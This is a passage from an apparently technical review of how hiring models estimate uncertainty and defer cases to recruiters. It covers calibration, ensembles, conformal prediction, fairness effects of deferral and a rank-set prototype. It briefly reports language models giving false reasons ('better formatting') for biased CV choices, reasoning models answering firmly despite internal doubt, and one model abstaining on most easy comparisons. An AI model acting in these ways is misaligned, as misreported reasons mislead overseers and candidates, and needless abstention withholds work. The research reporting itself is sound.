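The relabelling in this example is a crude form of recalibration. The developer takes past cases that the model didn't train on, compares the model's scores with what happened, and fits a rule that converts scores into probabilities. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve, which needs little data but may be the wrong shape. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that can only go up, which can match more shapes but needs more data.

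Even a good translation applies only to groups of people with the same score. A score of 0.41 can be calibrated overall and still be badly wrong for the few seafarers who receive it. Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez (2022) prove in *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection* that this can make a shortlist far too long or too short. Suppose an employer wants five suitable people from a pool of 100. Type A candidates are always suitable and type B candidates are suitable 5% of the time, but the model gives both types the same score, which can be perfectly calibrated over the whole population. A pool of only type A candidates needs a shortlist of five, while a pool of only type B candidates needs all 100. Because both pools get the same scores, the model shortlists the same number from each, and at least one shortlist is too long or too short by more than 47 people.

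### Disagreement among models

A single score doesn't show whether it is based on hundreds of careers or only two. To find out, a developer can retrain the model on slightly different data and see whether the score changes. The developer builds each new training set by drawing records at random from the original set, putting each one back after it is drawn, until the new set is the same size. Some records therefore appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all. Repeating this twenty times produces twenty models, together called an ensemble.

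The warehouse supervisor's score hardly changes between models, because every draw contains hundreds of careers like his. The radio officer's score depends on how often two seafarers appear in the draw. About one draw in seven contains neither of them, and others contain one of them two or three times. If eight models give her 0.80 and twelve give her 0.15, her average is 0.41, the same as the supervisor's.

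If p is the average score across the models, the total uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0.242 for both candidates. This total equals the average of the individual models' own values of p(1 − p), which estimates data uncertainty, plus the variance of their scores, which estimates model uncertainty. If all twenty models give the supervisor a score of 0.41, his data uncertainty is 0.242 and his model uncertainty is zero. The radio officer's data uncertainty is 0.141 and her model uncertainty is 0.101. A system that defers when model uncertainty is high would send a recruiter her file but not his, which Chow's rule can't do.

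But the models in an ensemble share their features, their design and most of their data, so they can also share a mistake. If the firm's records contain no seafarers at all, and every model has learned that a long employment gap lowers the score, all twenty may agree on a low score for the radio officer. Training twenty copies is also out of the question for a large language model. (The prototype on a hiring platform perturbs candidates' scores instead, to find the ranks that each could hold.)

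### Inputs unlike the training data

Developers can also ignore the prediction and measure how far a candidate is from anyone in the training data, a technique called out-of-distribution detection. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) credits Stephen Bates and colleagues with a version that has a known rate of false alarms. The developer takes, say, 999 past candidates whom the model didn't train on and measures the distance from each to the nearest training file. If four of them are further out than the radio officer, her p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. Someone from the same population as the past candidates would get a value this low 0.5% of the time. A system that flags everyone below 0.01 will therefore flag about 1% of ordinary candidates by mistake.

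The detector would catch the seafarer whom the ensemble misses, provided her career still looks unusual after a program has turned it into features. If the features are years in related jobs, level of education and length of gap, her nine years at sea may be recorded as "no related experience". That describes many people in the records, so the detector wouldn't flag her. Being unlike the training data is a reason to distrust a candidate's score, but the score may still be right. For example, the detector may flag a candidate for an unusual combination of degrees, even though the combination doesn't matter and the model would have judged the candidate correctly.

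### Conformal prediction

Unlike these estimates, conformal prediction guarantees a particular error rate. It uses an existing model to produce, instead of one answer, a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses it to decide which cases go to people.

Suppose the employer wants the set to be right 90% of the time and has 99 past candidates with known outcomes, none of them used in training. For each, the developer computes how badly the model did, as one minus the probability it gave to the true class. The 90th smallest of these 99 values becomes the cut-off. Say it is 0.70. For a new candidate, the set then includes every class to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30. Someone at 0.80 gets the set "suitable", and someone at 0.20 gets "unsuitable". The radio officer, at 0.41, gets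 both, and the system defers her. (If the model is accurate enough to push the cut-off below 0.50, the least certain candidates get an empty set, and Bary and colleagues defer those too.)

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new candidate is drawn from the same population as the past ones, her value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of the 99 past values and her own. It falls in the lowest 90 places 90% of the time, and in those cases the set contains her true class. The argument holds for any model, but a very inaccurate one will produce many sets that contain both classes.

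The 90% guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling past and new candidates together would make no statistical difference. If a local warehouse closes and its staff all apply in the same month, the new pool no longer resembles the old one and the guarantee no longer holds.

The guarantee is also an average over all candidates. If the sets are right for 91% of 980 ordinary candidates and 41% of 20 unusual ones, the overall figure is still 90%. The guarantee averages over sets of different sizes, too. If 60 of 100 candidates get a set containing both classes, which can't be wrong, all ten permitted errors may fall among the 40 whom the model decides itself, giving an error rate of 25% for those 40.

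Jin and Candès found a much worse case in a dataset of about 41,000 molecules, of which about 3% were active against HIV. The prediction sets met their guarantee almost exactly, but at 90% confidence, around 80% of the molecules marked as active were inactive. Even at 99% confidence, more than 35% of those marked as active were inactive.

Bary and colleagues keep the guarantee for deciding when to defer and add a rule for choosing the reviewer. Each file goes to the person who has been most accurate at telling apart the classes in its set. In a test on 10,000 images of skin lesions with simulated experts, this method needed 840 labels per expert, compared with 8,000 for learning to defer, and it was more accurate than every rival method with two of the three models tested. Much of the benefit would disappear in hiring, where there are only two classes and an uncertain set contains both. Every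 deferred file would go to the recruiter with the best overall record, so the radio officer's file would not reach the recruiter who used to work in shipping.

### Guarantees for a shortlist

Jin and Candès designed conformal selection so that its guarantee covers the people selected, which is what an employer needs. The employer chooses a limit q, and the method keeps the expected share of unsuitable people on the shortlist at or below q.

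In the version for yes-or-no outcomes, the method gives each new candidate a p-value equal to one plus the number of unsuitable past candidates who scored higher, divided by one plus the total number of past candidates. It then ranks the m new candidates and finds the longest shortlist whose last member, in place k, has a p-value of at most qk/m.

Suppose there are 199 past candidates, 50 new ones and a 20% limit on the share of the shortlist who are unsuitable. Five unsuitable past candidates outscored the new candidate in eighth place, so her p-value is (5 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.030, just under her threshold of 0.2 × 8/50 = 0.032. Seven outscored the person in ninth place, whose p-value of 0.040 is over the threshold of 0.036. If nobody further down passes either, the shortlist has eight names. A p-value cut-off of 0.030 should let through at most 1.5 unsuitable people (3% of 50), which is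 less than 20% of eight.

In the one hiring test that Jin and Candès ran, on 215 recruitment records from the data-sharing site Kaggle, the method kept the average share of wrong selections within limits of 10%, 20% and 50% over 100 random splits of the data. At the two looser limits, the better versions of the method found nearly all the qualified people. Jin and Candès took a job offer as proof that someone was qualified. Random splitting also makes the past and new candidates exchangeable, so the result confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that one year's candidates resemble the next year's.

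A strict limit can miss many suitable cases. On the HIV data, a limit of 10% produced a list of about 26 molecules out of some 8,000, which included only 8% of the active ones. With a limit of 50%, the list included 41% of them. A strict limit suits a laboratory that pays for each test. In hiring, it harms the suitable people left off the list, and Jin and Candès suggest reversing the method to limit the share of qualified people among those the system screens out.

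The reversed promise, which limits the share of rejected candidates who are suitable, protects candidates only if the limit is well below the share of suitable people in the whole pool. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidates are suitable and the employer sets the limit at 5%. Rejecting 900 people at random would, on average, reject 45 suitable ones. That is 5% of those rejected, which is within the limit, but 90% of all the suitable candidates.

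Calibrated subset selection, a method by Wang and colleagues, looks for the smallest shortlist guaranteed to contain at least k suitable people on average over many pools of m candidates. For each possible score threshold, it calculates the share of past candidates who both scored above it and turned out to be suitable. It then picks the highest threshold at which this share is at least k/m plus a safety margin of √(ln(2/α)/2n), where n is the number of past candidates and α is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

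The margin is larger when the employer has less data. With a target of five suitable people out of 100 and α at 10%, a firm with 10,000 past records has to aim for 6.2, one with 1,000 records for 8.9, and one with 100 records for 17.2, which may mean shortlisting almost everyone. A variant that handles demographic groups separately lengthens the list for any group with less data, so the burden of the uncertainty falls on the employer rather than the candidates. The shortlist from a single pool can still contain far fewer suitable people than the average. At the 80% level, Wang and colleagues' formula for a single pool gives no guarantee for a target of five, and guarantees about ten suitable people for a target of twenty.

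A test of calibrated subset selection used US Census records, with simulated pools of 100 people in which about one in five was "qualified". The method met its target more often than the guaranteed 90% of the time, and it produced longer lists to compensate when the model was less accurate. Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which have no safety margin, did not reliably produce enough qualified people. These data aren't from hiring either, and the model predicted whether someone had a job, which is very different from predicting whether they would be good at one.

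### Language models that read CVs

When an employer asks a language model to assess a CV, the model produces a written verdict but no ready-made probability that the candidate is suitable. The employer can ask the model to state its confidence, ask the same question several times and count how often the verdict changes, or let the model decline to decide.

Stated confidence did badly in the test closest to recruitment. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) had language models sort the abstracts of scientific papers for literature reviews and give each decision a confidence between 0 and 1. The models were poorly calibrated, and calibration was often worst in those that found nearly all the relevant papers. Pairing two models, with one criticising the other, helped.

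A model's internal activity may indicate its uncertainty better than the confidence it reports. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) describes a company's question-answering system with a separate estimator that uses this activity. Withholding the least confident 14% of answers raised precision from 0.90 to 0.94, but reaching 0.95 required withholding 30%. Reviewers would therefore have found far fewer errors in the additional 16% than in the first 14%.

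In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models decline to answer when they should. They gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer, for instance because a key fact was missing or the premise was false. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at declining, on average, and some expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a firm answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem has no solution but answer anyway. The models in *AbstentionBench*, including GPT-4o and o1, are now well out of date, so its scores are a poor guide to current systems, but it does show that abstention need not improve as other abilities do.

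The results for CVs are quite different. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of CVs for real job advertisements. In some pairs, one candidate had all the other's qualifications plus one, two or three more. In others, the candidates were equally qualified and their CVs differed only in wording and in signs of race and gender. Nine language models had to pick the better candidate or abstain. Most of the CVs were synthetic, but the table shows results for five of the models on software-engineering pairs based on real, anonymised CVs from Reddit. The third column is what remains after the first two.

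| Model | Picked the better candidate | Abstained although one was better | Picked the weaker candidate | Abstained when the two were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 8% | 0% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 13% | 0% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 57% | 0% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 21% | 13% | 50% |

The first four models almost never picked the weaker candidate. If anything, they were too cautious, and Llama 3.3 would have sent more than half of these fairly easy comparisons to a recruiter. The results probably differ from those of *AbstentionBench* partly because the CV test offered abstention as an answer option, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues mainly measured whether models would volunteer it. They also found that a carefully written instruction helped. But real pairs of candidates are seldom nested in this way. Choosing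 between nine years at sea and six in a warehouse requires judging what each is worth, which the test leaves out.

Asking a language model the same question repeatedly is the equivalent of using an ensemble. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) tried a similar method on job interviews. A language model wrote each answer in three styles with the same content, and a check deferred all three versions to a person unless they led to the same decision. In an early round, one assessment method advanced one version of an answer about duplicate orders and rejected the other two.

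For such a check to be useful, the decisions it defers must be wrong more often than decisions overall. In the validation round, 26 of 192 decisions (14%) disagreed with the reference judgements. The check also deferred 26 decisions, and 11 of those (42%) were among the disagreements. In the final test, only 4% of decisions disagreed before the check was applied, and one of the 11 decisions it deferred to a person was a disagreement. Alsayed also compared four complete methods in the final test. Their coverage ranged from 71% to 93% and their disagreement from 2% to 4.5%, and none was better than another on both measures. These results rest on synthetic answers and on reference judgements made mostly by the same family of models, so a disagreement may not be an error.

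### Outcomes that nobody recorded

These studies often use synthetic candidates because records of real ones lack the necessary outcomes. An employer who invites only people scoring above 0.60 has no outcomes for the rest, so it can't compute a calibration error below that score or draw a risk-coverage curve for its rejections. This is the selective labels problem, and conformal methods don't solve it. Jin and Candès point out that the past candidates on file may be more competent than average, which would break the exchangeability these methods assume.

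Hiring records can be misleading even for candidates who score above the threshold. Suppose that 100 people score 0.60 and exactly 60 of them are suitable, so the score is accurate. Recruiters interview them all and hire 50, of whom 40 do well. The firm never learns that 20 of the 50 people it rejected would also have done well, so its records show a success rate of 80%. If a developer recalibrates the model on these records, a score of 0.60 will become 0.80, and the system will then advance similar candidates without the review they needed.

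Drug researchers often avoid the problem by testing a random sample of their whole library of molecules, which makes the tested and untested ones exchangeable. An employer could do the same by extending the random choice described earlier from a band of scores to all candidates, and giving those chosen a trial period or a work test. With 100 people, calibrated subset selection would still have the wide margin above.

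### When a prejudiced model is confident

Suppose an employer has a label for every past candidate because it uses its recruiters' old decisions. The records include 1,000 people who took time off to care for family. Half were suitable, but the recruiters marked only 50 as suitable. A model trained on these labels gives the next such candidate a score of 0.05.

None of the methods in this section would detect a problem with that score. It is calibrated, since 5% of such people are labeled "suitable". The models in an ensemble would agree on it because each training sample contains hundreds of these records. For the same reason, the candidate wouldn't look unusual. A conformal set would contain only "unsuitable" and would match the recruiters' label 95% of the time. With the costs used earlier for Chow's rule, the model rejects everyone below 0.125, so no recruiter sees the file, although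 a true probability of 0.50, four times that threshold, would have justified a review.

Oddly, a less consistent prejudice would do less harm. If only half of the recruiters had marked people down in this way and the rest had judged correctly, about 27% of the group would carry the label "suitable". The model would score them near 0.27, inside the deferral band, and a person would read their files. (That person might be one of the prejudiced half.)

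Switching from recruiters' decisions to later job performance helps only if the performance ratings are fair. Fabris and colleagues cite evidence that stereotypes about competence lower supervisors' ratings of women and Black employees, and that minority staff are at a disadvantage when ratings depend on getting on well with a manager. Deleting race and gender from the inputs doesn't solve this, because names, spoken languages and tone of voice can stand in for them.

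To find such errors, an employer needs cases where it knows the right answer without relying on its own records, such as the pairs of equal candidates that Castleman and colleagues constructed. When the CVs revealed race and gender through awards or memberships, the models wrongly preferred a White man to his equal in 14% of pairs, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. Some models gave "better formatting" as the reason for a choice when the formatting was much the same. Many earlier studies of hiring found bias in the opposite direction, but the models should have abstained on these pairs because the candidates were equal.

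An employer could test its own system in the same way, using two copies of the radio officer's CV, one with the fourteen-month gap when she looked after her father and one without it. The difference between the two scores would show how much the gap counts against her, however confident the model is in either score. The employer would still have to think of testing for gaps and decide whether a gap should count at all.

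## Tests on recorded data: accuracy and who gets deferred

An estimate of uncertainty is useful only if deferring the uncertain cases leads to better decisions. Researchers usually test this by simulating deferral on past cases with known answers. They get two labels for each case, one from the model and one from a person working without the model. They then use the person's label for every case the deferral rule would defer and the model's label for the rest, and count how many are right.

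This design lets researchers test any threshold or rule with one set of labels. But it assumes that people decide a deferred case exactly as they would have decided it alone. The people who supplied the labels saw a mix of easy and hard cases, and nobody told them that a model was unsure. In a working system, a reviewer gets mostly hard cases and may know why. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 226 people that casts doubt on the assumption.

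Many tests also simulate the person, since training a deferral rule can take more labels than people can supply. For CIFAR-10H, a popular set of everyday images, 2,571 people labelled 200 images each. Bary and colleagues used it to test standard methods that needed 50,000 labels per reviewer, so they generated the training labels at random, based on how often the real people had mistaken one class for another. Simulated reviewers like these make a realistic number of mistakes, but they are as likely to misjudge a clear picture of a cat as a blurry one.

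### Gains with simulated and real reviewers

Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer on two sets of records, predicting which of about 11,000 criminal defendants would reoffend and which of about 67,000 patients had other conditions that raise the risk of death. They simulated every reviewer with a second classifier that had one extra piece of information. For the defendants, this was whether the person had gone on to commit a violent offence, which gives away part of the answer. The simulated reviewer misjudged 24% of defendants and 16% of patients, while the model misjudged 29% and 21%.

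In another test, they made the reviewer inconsistent by flipping its answers 30% of the time for younger defendants and for male patients. The reviewer was then less accurate overall than the model, but the best teams were more accurate than either. Learning to defer sent the reviewer more of the cases it was good at, and on the defendants' records roughly the first 40% of deferrals made the team more accurate. When the deferral rule ignored the reviewer's strengths, the first 10% of deferrals improved accuracy little more than the last 10%. The most accurate teams also had the highest minimum accuracy across four subgroups.

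That is encouraging, but the reviewer's weakness depended on a single feature, age or sex, which made it easy to learn. A recruiter who undervalues years at sea only when an employment gap follows them would be much harder to detect.

More recent papers report gains of a few points over earlier versions of learning to defer. Mou and colleagues, whose system tracks changes in a reviewer's accuracy, ran the tests in the table. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one.

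| Data | Reviewers | Gain over ordinary learning to defer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday images | Simulated from the accuracy curves of three real people | 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points |
| Everyday images | The same three people's real answers, 200 each | 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points |
| Chest X-rays, general patients | Simulated from a study of tired radiologists | AUROC up from 0.79 to 0.84 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency patients | Simulated from the same study | AUROC up from 0.77 to 0.81 |
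| Abusive tweets | Simulated from three invented curves | 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points |

The system has no fixed deferral rate. The simulations give an advantage to a method that adapts to the reviewer. Mou and colleagues amplified the radiologists' decline to make differences between methods visible, and for the tweets they chose curves that cross the model's own accuracy at least once. The second row is better evidence because real people find some images harder than others, but the smallest of its three gains could be chance. These people also worked without a model, so the test still assumes that deferral would not change their answers.

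Other methods aim to use fewer labels. DeSalvo and colleagues matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the reviewers' answers. On the everyday images, Bary and colleagues' conformal method was competitive using 1,500 labels per reviewer instead of 50,000.

### When deferral widens the gap between groups

Overall accuracy can rise even as accuracy falls for some people. Suppose a model judges 100 candidates from each of two groups and defers those it is unsure about.

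| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident cases | 80, of which 78 right | 60, of which 40 right |
| Unsure cases | 20, of which 12 right | 40, of which 30 right |
| Accuracy on all 100 | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy on the cases the model keeps | 97.5% | 66.7% |

Deferral raises the model's overall accuracy from 80% to 84%, so an employer who checks only that figure will think deferral is working. But the accuracy gap between the groups grows from 20 points to about 31. Accuracy for Group B falls because the model is right less often about this group when it is confident (67%) than when it is unsure (75%).

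Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this widening on five datasets of images and text. They chose data in which models are known to take shortcuts. In one dataset of chest X-rays, the task is to spot fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

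On photos of celebrities, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model deferred more. On three of the other datasets, including the X-rays, that group's accuracy rose at some deferral rates and fell at others. On the last dataset, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, deferring half the cases raised the worst-served group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

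To explain this, Jones and colleagues place every case on a line, with correct answers to the right of zero, wrong ones to the left, and more confident answers further out. The model defers on cases near zero, so its accuracy on the rest depends on how many lie at each end. In an invented example, three groups' cases form bell curves of equal width, and the model keeps only cases more than one standard deviation from zero. Accuracy then rises from 84% to 96% for one group and from 60% to 68% for another, but falls from 40% to 32% for the third. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, deferral raises accuracy for a group if the model was right about it more than half the time and lowers it otherwise.

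A benchmark tests whether the gap has to widen when one group starts behind. It keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the real system, but chooses which ones at random, regardless of group. In the example of groups A and B, this would give 92% and 76%, which narrows the gap to 17 points. The real systems did worse than the benchmark for the worst-served group.

Training the model to reduce its error on whichever group had the highest error largely solved the problem in the tests. Deferral then helped every group, although small gaps remained on two datasets. The method requires each person's group to be recorded in the training data. An employer may not have that information, and is unlikely to have thought of "former seafarers" as a group.

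These figures leave out the reviewer's decisions, which also affect the candidates. If a reviewer gets every deferred case in the example right, 98 people in group A and 80 in group B receive a correct decision. The gap is still 18 points, because the classifier was confident in 20 of its errors in group B and did not defer them. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time for both groups, the gap is 20 points, the same as without deferral. If she is right 90% of the time for group A but 60% for group B, the gap grows to 32 points.

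Madras and colleagues measured fairness for the classifier and reviewer together. Their training method can penalize differences between two groups' false positive and false negative rates, calculated after the reviewer has decided. When the simulated reviewer was strongly biased, their system deferred at different rates for the two groups to counteract the bias.

This has not become standard practice. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) finds that, in medical imaging, benchmarks for human-AI teams don't measure fairness and fairness benchmarks leave out deferral. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its method has no fairness constraint.

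### Cases on which retrained models disagree

The choice of uncertainty estimate also affects the gaps. Jones and colleagues mainly used the confidence of a single model. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, instead train 101 models on resampled versions of the same data, and defer a case when too many of them disagree. They measure agreement by self-consistency, the probability that two models picked at random give the same answer. If, out of B models, B₀ answer "no" and B₁ answer "yes", it is

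1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

In the earlier ensemble of twenty models, eight would invite the radio officer and twelve would reject her, so her self-consistency is 1 − (2 × 8 × 12)/(20 × 19) = 0.49. Whether she gets an interview depends on which model the employer happened to train. The warehouse supervisor's self-consistency is 1, because every model rejects him.

Cooper and colleagues defer cases with a self-consistency below 0.75, so they accept a prediction only if at least 87 of the 101 models agree on it. When they used random forests, a common type of model, on the COMPAS records of defendants, almost half the cases fell below this limit. For nearly a quarter of the cases, the prediction was close to a coin toss.

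They also tried a version that defers less. It replaces each of the 101 models with the majority vote of many models, and these votes disagree less often. The table gives error rates for both versions, counting only the people the system didn't defer. Each cell lists the groups in the order given in the first column.

| Error and groups | Single model | Deferral where models disagree | Deferral where majority votes disagree |
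|---|---|---|---|
| Positive cases missed in census income data: women, men | 5.3%, 11.6% | 3.5%, 7.6% | 4.9%, 10.7% |
| Positive cases missed in New York mortgage data: Hispanic or Latino, others | 10.1%, 9.4% | 3.3%, 2.2% | 8.0%, 5.8% |
| People wrongly predicted to reoffend: non-white, white | 14.7%, 12.6% | 11.4%, 8.4% | 12.9%, 11.1% |

Errors fell for every group. The gap between men and women narrowed, the gap in the mortgage data widened slightly, and the changes in the reoffending data were too small to distinguish from chance. Cooper and colleagues conclude that most standard datasets show little unfairness once the arbitrary predictions are removed, and that much of the unfairness reported in earlier papers came from testing only a few models.

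These results look much better than those of Jones and colleagues, probably because the gaps between groups were small to begin with. Their theory predicts that deferral does the most harm when a model starts out much worse for one group, and they chose data where this was the case.

Disagreement between models also predicted errors well. On the income data, the average error rate was close to 40% among the deferred cases, compared with 17% for single models on all cases. But self-consistency measures only how much the models agree, so 101 models can all make the same mistake, as they would if they had all learned from prejudiced recruiters' decisions.

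### Whether deferral helps the person deferred

Deferral rates can differ between groups even when error rates don't. In the income data, the simpler version of Cooper and colleagues' method deferred men much more often than women. They consider this acceptable because the alternative is less accurate and more arbitrary decisions about one group. They rarely found large differences in other data.

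When deferral rates differ between groups, the reason matters. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports on a model that predicts whether pupils will answer a question correctly and defers 20% of cases. The rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender category, but 15–18% for younger year groups and 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributes the difference between year groups to harder mathematics in the later years and does not consider it unfair.

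A classifier may also defer a case because its training data had too few similar examples. When Pesenti and colleagues removed examples of one class of tweets from the training data, that class's share of the deferred cases rose from about half to about 90%. The radio officer would be deferred because of this shortage, not because her file is especially hard to judge.

Rare outcomes can have a similar effect. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral rules on a set of chest X-rays where 3% of the training images belonged to the rarer class. Each rule was set to defer about 10% of all cases, but the rules deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. If the rare cases are the patients who are ill, they may be glad that a radiologist will look at their scans.

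Whether deferral helps a candidate depends on what the decision would have been without it. Suppose a system defers 40 people from one group and the recruiter invites half of them to interview. The group gains 10 interviews if the old threshold would have invited 10 of the 40, but loses 10 if it would have invited 30. The deferral rate is the same in both cases, so an employer also has to record what the model would have decided and what the recruiter then did. A review can only improve the radio officer's chances, because the employer's threshold would reject her.

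Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, argue that deferral is often a burden. They analyse lending and predictions of reoffending in the UK. A deferred loan applicant waits longer and depends on one loan officer's judgement, while someone with a similar ability to repay who isn't deferred gets a quick and consistent decision. The paper also cites evidence that most human overrides of a model are no better than random or favour people already better off. A small minority of decision-makers improve on the model, but nobody knows how to identify them in advance. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* points out that the pattern of deferrals in a lending system could also reveal applicants' demographic characteristics, which is a privacy risk.

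Sargeant and colleagues recommend showing the reviewer every prediction and adding a yellow flag to the uncertain ones. Everyone then goes through the same process, and the reviewer keeps whatever information the prediction contains. Sargeant and colleagues think this would be easier to defend under UK discrimination law, where a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage needs a proportionate justification. They don't claim it leads to better decisions. A loan officer might treat the flag as a reason to refuse, which would leave an applicant whom the model had narrowly favoured worse off than with no review.

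## A prototype on a hiring platform and what recruiters said

A prototype for hiring also shows people how uncertain the model's predictions are instead of withholding them. Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, built it on top of a commercial platform that scores candidates against a job description. Bran Knowles is one of the authors, and three others work at IBM Research in Dublin. Nair and colleagues do not name the platform, but the fifth author works for the hiring platform Workable. *Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence with Guarantees*, a page in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists Workable as a use case of AutoFair, the EU project that funded the work.

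A recruiter normally gets a list of candidates ranked by score. The prototype replaces each candidate's single rank with a rank set, which contains all the ranks the candidate could hold and the probability of each.

### From one score to a set of ranks

Nair and colleagues treat the scoring model as a black box. They can send it a file and read the score, but they can't retrain it or look inside, so they can't use an ensemble. They send it many altered copies of each candidate's file, each with some features hidden at random. LIME, a method for explaining predictions, alters inputs in a similar way. One copy of the radio officer's file might leave out her level of education, and another might leave out her employment gap. If her score changes a lot from copy to copy, it depends heavily on particular features.

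The program then simulates many rounds of ranking. In each round, it picks one of the collected scores at random for each candidate and ranks everyone by those scores. The results form a matrix in which p_ij is the share of rounds where candidate i came in place j. Each row is one candidate's rank set. Nair and colleagues ignore probabilities below 0.01.

They then compute three numbers from each row:

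expected rank = Σ_j p_ij × j

entropy = −Σ_j p_ij × log p_ij

variance = Σ_j p_ij × (j − expected rank)²

(The entropy formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, without which no value could be positive. The values in its results are all positive.)

The expected rank is the candidate's average place. Entropy is zero for a candidate who always comes in the same place, and it rises as the probability spreads over more places, regardless of how far apart they are. Variance also depends on that distance.

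Suppose three people, A, B and C, apply. A always scores 80 and C always scores 70, whichever features the program hides. B scores 90 in half of the copies, which makes the order B, A, C, and 60 in the other half, which makes it A, C, B.

| Candidate | Chance of 1st | Chance of 2nd | Chance of 3rd | Expected rank | Entropy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 80) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
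| B (90 or 60) | 50% | 0% | 50% | 2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| C (always 70) | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

All three have the same entropy, although only B's score is uncertain. A and C move up and down because B does. B's rank has the highest variance here, but variance can also mislead in a large pool. If 200 candidates score within two points of one another, a change of one point can move any of them dozens of places, so their ranks would all have a high variance even though their scores are nearly fixed. Measuring the spread of each candidate's scores would avoid this problem, and the program has those scores before it ranks anyone. B's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, while A's and C's have none.

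An employer with a fixed number of interview slots needs a different figure, the chance that a candidate ranks high enough to get one. This is the sum of the first entries in the candidate's row, one for each slot. With one slot, A and B each have a 50% chance and C has none. With two slots, A is certain of an interview, and B and C each have a 50% chance. The recruiter should then read B's file, because deciding B's place also decides C's. Nair and colleagues' three measures don't include this figure, but it can be calculated from their matrix.

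### Two tables on the recruiter's screen

Recruiters are used to ranked lists, so the prototype keeps one and adds a switch. With the switch off, the screen shows the platform's usual ranking. With it on, the main table lists candidates by expected rank, and a second table lists candidates with high entropy. The recruiter can change the proportion of high-entropy candidates to explore more or less widely.

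By contrast, *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) reports that most of the advertised AI recruiting dashboards it examined had no explicit notice that AI had generated the results.

The second table applies Knowles and colleagues' principle of curiosity by showing people whom a ranking would leave out. This is weaker than deferral, because a system that defers must hand over every case that meets its rule, while the prototype only suggests some extra files and lets the recruiter turn the suggestions off.

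Entropy is also a poor way to choose those files. Suppose one candidate is equally likely to finish in any place from 701st to 750th, and another is equally likely to finish 1st or 300th. The first has an entropy of 3.9 and the second 0.69, so the first would go higher in the table. But the first has no chance of making a shortlist of 50, while the second might be the best person in the pool.

Ignoring small probabilities can make this worse. A candidate who is equally likely to finish in any of 200 places has a 0.5% chance of each, which is below the prototype's 1% cut-off. If the program drops these probabilities before it calculates entropy, the candidates whose rank is most uncertain get an entropy of zero. Nair and colleagues don't state which step comes first.

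The radio officer's features determine whether she would appear in the second table. Hiding parts of her file shows how much the score depends on them, not how much training data the model had on people like her. Masking uses only one model, unlike an ensemble, so a score based on two seafarers may look perfectly steady. A prejudiced model may also look steady if several features carry the same prejudice. Masking and the detector for unusual inputs both fail if the platform has recorded her years at sea as "no related experience".

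### Sixteen job listings

Nair and colleagues tried the method on real job descriptions and anonymised profiles from the platform. They assumed a pool of 1,000 candidates for each job and a recruiter who looks at 50 of them. They compared the top 50 by the platform's single score with the top 50 by expected rank.

Their main measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of names on both lists divided by the number of names on either. If two lists of 50 share s names, this is s/(100 − s), so a similarity of 0.25 means 20 shared names. The table converts the results for nine of the 16 listings into shared names. A second measure, rank-biased overlap, runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of the lists.

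| Job listing | Shared names out of 50 | Rank-biased overlap | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceutical warehouse associate | 41 | 0.71 | 2.89 |
| Office administrator | 24 | 0.16 | 3.47 |
| Payroll implementation specialist | 20 | 0.23 | 3.39 |
| Data engineer (first listing) | 15 | 0.24 | 3.15 |
| ReactJS developer | 12 | 0.22 | 3.50 |
| Clinical content builder | 11 | 0.19 | 2.67 |
| Data engineer (second listing) | 4 | 0.05 | 3.21 |
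| Sales executive | 1 | 0.00 | 3.18 |
| Business development and sponsorships manager | 0 | 0.00 | 3.09 |

The median across all 16 listings is 13 shared names. Two lists drawn at random from a pool of 1,000 would share 2.5 names on average, so the two methods' lists for the jobs at the bottom of the table overlap about as much as they would by chance. Only the lists for the warehouse job share more than half their names.

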